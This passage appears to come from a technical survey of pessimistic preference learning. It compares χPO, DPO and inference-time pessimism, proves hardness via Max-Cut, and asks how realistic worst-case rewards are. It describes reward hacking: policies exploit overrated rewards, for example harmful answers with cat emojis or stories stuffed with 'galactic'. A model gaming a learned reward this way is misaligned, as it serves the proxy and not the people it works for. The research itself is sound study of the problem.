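An answer below the minimum has a negative error, so only the error at the comparator matters. For the triangle of three features, the semidefinite relaxation gives 1, while the true worst value is $4/3$. If a response with a known reward of 1.2 is available, the learner chooses it instead. This lowers the guaranteed value by only 0.13, but the loss is 2.8 if the fitted reward of 4 is correct.

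A valid lower bound therefore provides much of the benefit of an exact solution, as long as it is reasonably tight for at least one good policy. For a neural reward model, such a bound may be a more useful goal than the exact minimum.

### Guarantees from a single fit

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proposes chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), which trains a policy directly on comparisons without constructing a version space. Like DPO, it treats the policy as an implicit reward model and fits the Bradley–Terry model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. A response's implicit reward is $\beta\log w$ in DPO and $\beta(w+\log w)$ in χPO, where $w$ is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy.

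The extra term limits how far the policy can move toward a response with an overestimated reward. With $\beta=0.05$, one more unit of reward multiplies $w$ by about 485 million under DPO, but under χPO it adds at most about 20 to $w$ once $w$ is above 1. The term has the same effect as adding the chi-squared penalty, which comes from the worst case over all functions close to the fit.

For a suitable $\beta$, and with high probability, χPO's shortfall against a comparator is at most a constant times

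$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C_1\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C_1=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_c}\!\left[\frac{\pi_c(\tau)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\right].$$

Here $R$ is the largest reward, $V$ bounds the differences between implicit rewards, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. As with FREEHAND, the data need to cover only the comparator. The theorem assumes that the policy class contains the ideal penalized policy and that training finds the best fit. Finding that fit can still be hard for a neural network, but the fit uses only real comparisons, with no artificial examples that contradict them. If the learner sets $\beta$ without knowing $C_1$, the bound contains $C_1$ instead of $\sqrt{C_1}$, which makes it ten times larger when $C_1=100$.

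The paper illustrates the method with a baseline response that has reward 0.5 and two rare responses, each with reference probability $1/(2n)$. One rare response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but if neither appears in the data, both assignments fit equally well. The remaining response always has reward 0. Take $n=100$ and $\beta=0.1$, and suppose the fitted reward has the wrong assignment. DPO then gives the rare response with reward 0 about 60% of the time, for an average reward of 0.20. χPO gives it about 3% of the time and averages 0.47. An exact max-min search could guarantee only 0.5, about 0.03 more than χPO gets. A larger $\beta$ would help DPO here, but the paper constructs a harder problem in which no $\beta$ is enough.

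Some methods that avoid a version space can still fail. Liu et al., Cen et al., and others add a term to DPO that rewards the policy for imitating reference responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proves that this objective can fail to give the same kind of guarantee without a convexity condition that language models do not meet.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the chi-squared penalty without training a new policy. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, has three steps:

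1. Sample $N$ responses from the reference policy and score them with one fitted reward $\hat r$.
2. Find a threshold $\lambda$ such that the average of $\max(0,(\hat r-\lambda)/\beta)$ over these responses is 1.
3. Sample new responses and accept each with probability proportional to this quantity, so that any response scoring below the threshold is rejected.

If $\varepsilon$ is the fitted reward's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses, the shortfall is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_1}$. Huang and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm that knows only the fitted reward and its average error can improve on this by more than a constant factor, however much computation it uses.

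For problems with logged numerical rewards, *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* (2023) reduces cautious policy learning to one call to a supervised learner. The algorithm builds the pessimism into an artificial dataset, and its guarantee covers any policy class that the supervised learner can optimize over.

These methods do not make exact search redundant, because their coverage measures ignore the structure of the reward class. In the example about citing sources, $C_1$ is a million, while FREEHAND's $C^2$ is 0.5. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* acknowledges that some earlier methods have tighter coverage measures, which its own techniques do not appear able to achieve.

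### Is FREEHAND's guarantee itself hard to reach?

The hardness of finding the worst reward does not by itself show that FREEHAND's guarantee is hard to reach, since another algorithm might reach it by different means. For the Max-Cut rewards, however, a short extension of the earlier proof rules this out under a standard assumption. (Like that proof, it is an illustration and not a published theorem.)

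1. Give the learner two options, a response with known reward $c$ or a policy that draws a random edge response $e_i+e_j$. The learner may also mix them.
2. Comparisons of single features look the same for every combination of signs, so the learner's choice cannot depend on which combination is true.
3. Suppose that the true signs give the largest cut. The edge policy's true value is then its worst value, and no other reward that fits well can be much lower. Its coverage coefficient is at most $6\sqrt n$ for $n$ features.
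4. With polynomially many comparisons, FREEHAND's guarantee therefore requires the learner to do almost as well as the better of the two options.
5. The learner must then favor the edge policy if its worst value is clearly above $c$, and the known response if it is clearly below. Trying different values of $c$ reveals the largest cut.

Coin flips can simulate the annotators, so a fast learner with this guarantee would give a fast randomized algorithm for Max-Cut, which would imply NP = RP. χPO does not contradict this result, because the data never contain the edge responses, so $C_1$ is infinite for the edge policy. The hard part is using the structure of the reward class to judge responses that are absent from the data. As before, the proof for narrow networks does not extend to wide ones.

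Published computational lower bounds mostly concern other learning problems. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) lists hardness results for exploration, partially observed environments and linear value functions, but none for learning from a fixed set of comparisons. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (2024) uses cryptography to show that reinforcement learning is computationally harder than supervised learning. It also shows that offline reinforcement learning reduces efficiently to regression when the data cover every policy, but pessimism is unnecessary in that case.

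Huang and colleagues prove a computational limit for choosing responses with a fitted reward. Any algorithm that matches their best possible error must sample at least about $1/\varepsilon$ responses in the worst case. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ that is about 100, while their own algorithm needs about 1,000 when $C_1=100$ and rewards are at most 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both counts are modest, whereas the number of sign combinations an exhaustive search must check grows exponentially.

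Other limits come from the data, and an exact solver would not help with them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that the error of any purely offline method has a lower bound that depends on coverage and dimension. Without the Bradley–Terry model, even good coverage of one policy may not be enough. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* gives an example with only two candidate preference models in which every algorithm has an expected error of at least $1/8$ for one of them, however many comparisons it has. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) likewise finds that general preferences require a stronger form of coverage than rewards do.

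### How realistic are the worst cases?

One objection is that trained reward models may look nothing like worst-case constructions. The worst plausible reward might then be unlike anyone's real preferences, which would make an exact solution less valuable, or gradient descent might find it easily in practice, which would make an exact solution less necessary.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* illustrates the first issue with a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. The training data may contain almost no harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model can overrate such answers with almost no effect on its average error, and the policy may then learn to produce them. If 1,000 harmful styles do not overlap, at least one makes up no more than 0.1% of the data. With enough such styles, no data distribution can rule out this failure for a given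 average error.

The argument proves that such a reward exists, but not that training would produce it. Lukas points out that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests, and says it is not yet known how far these failures explain the errors seen in RLHF.

Experiments show that ordinary training produces errors that a policy can exploit, as when the stories all came to include the word "galactic". *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* also trained models to summarize Reddit posts. After one pass over the data with a standard penalty, DPO won 55.8% of comparisons with a baseline and χPO won 56.5%. After four passes with a penalty one-tenth as strong, DPO won 0.5% and χPO won 51.6%. The damage therefore depends heavily on how strongly training optimizes the policy. But neither experiment shows that the true reward was close to the worst one consistent with the data.

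There is less evidence about how hard the search is, and it is mixed. Extra width can remove barriers, but ordinary retraining missed much of the disagreement that exact search found, even for small linear classifiers.

To test whether worst cases are realistic, researchers could search for policies that score high under the fitted reward but low under another plausible reward, and ask annotators to compare those policies' responses with reference responses. If annotators often agreed with the low scores, ignoring the worst case would be dangerous. If they rarely did, the max-min rule would be rejecting good policies for little benefit. Either way, the new comparisons would shrink the version space where the policy's value is most uncertain.
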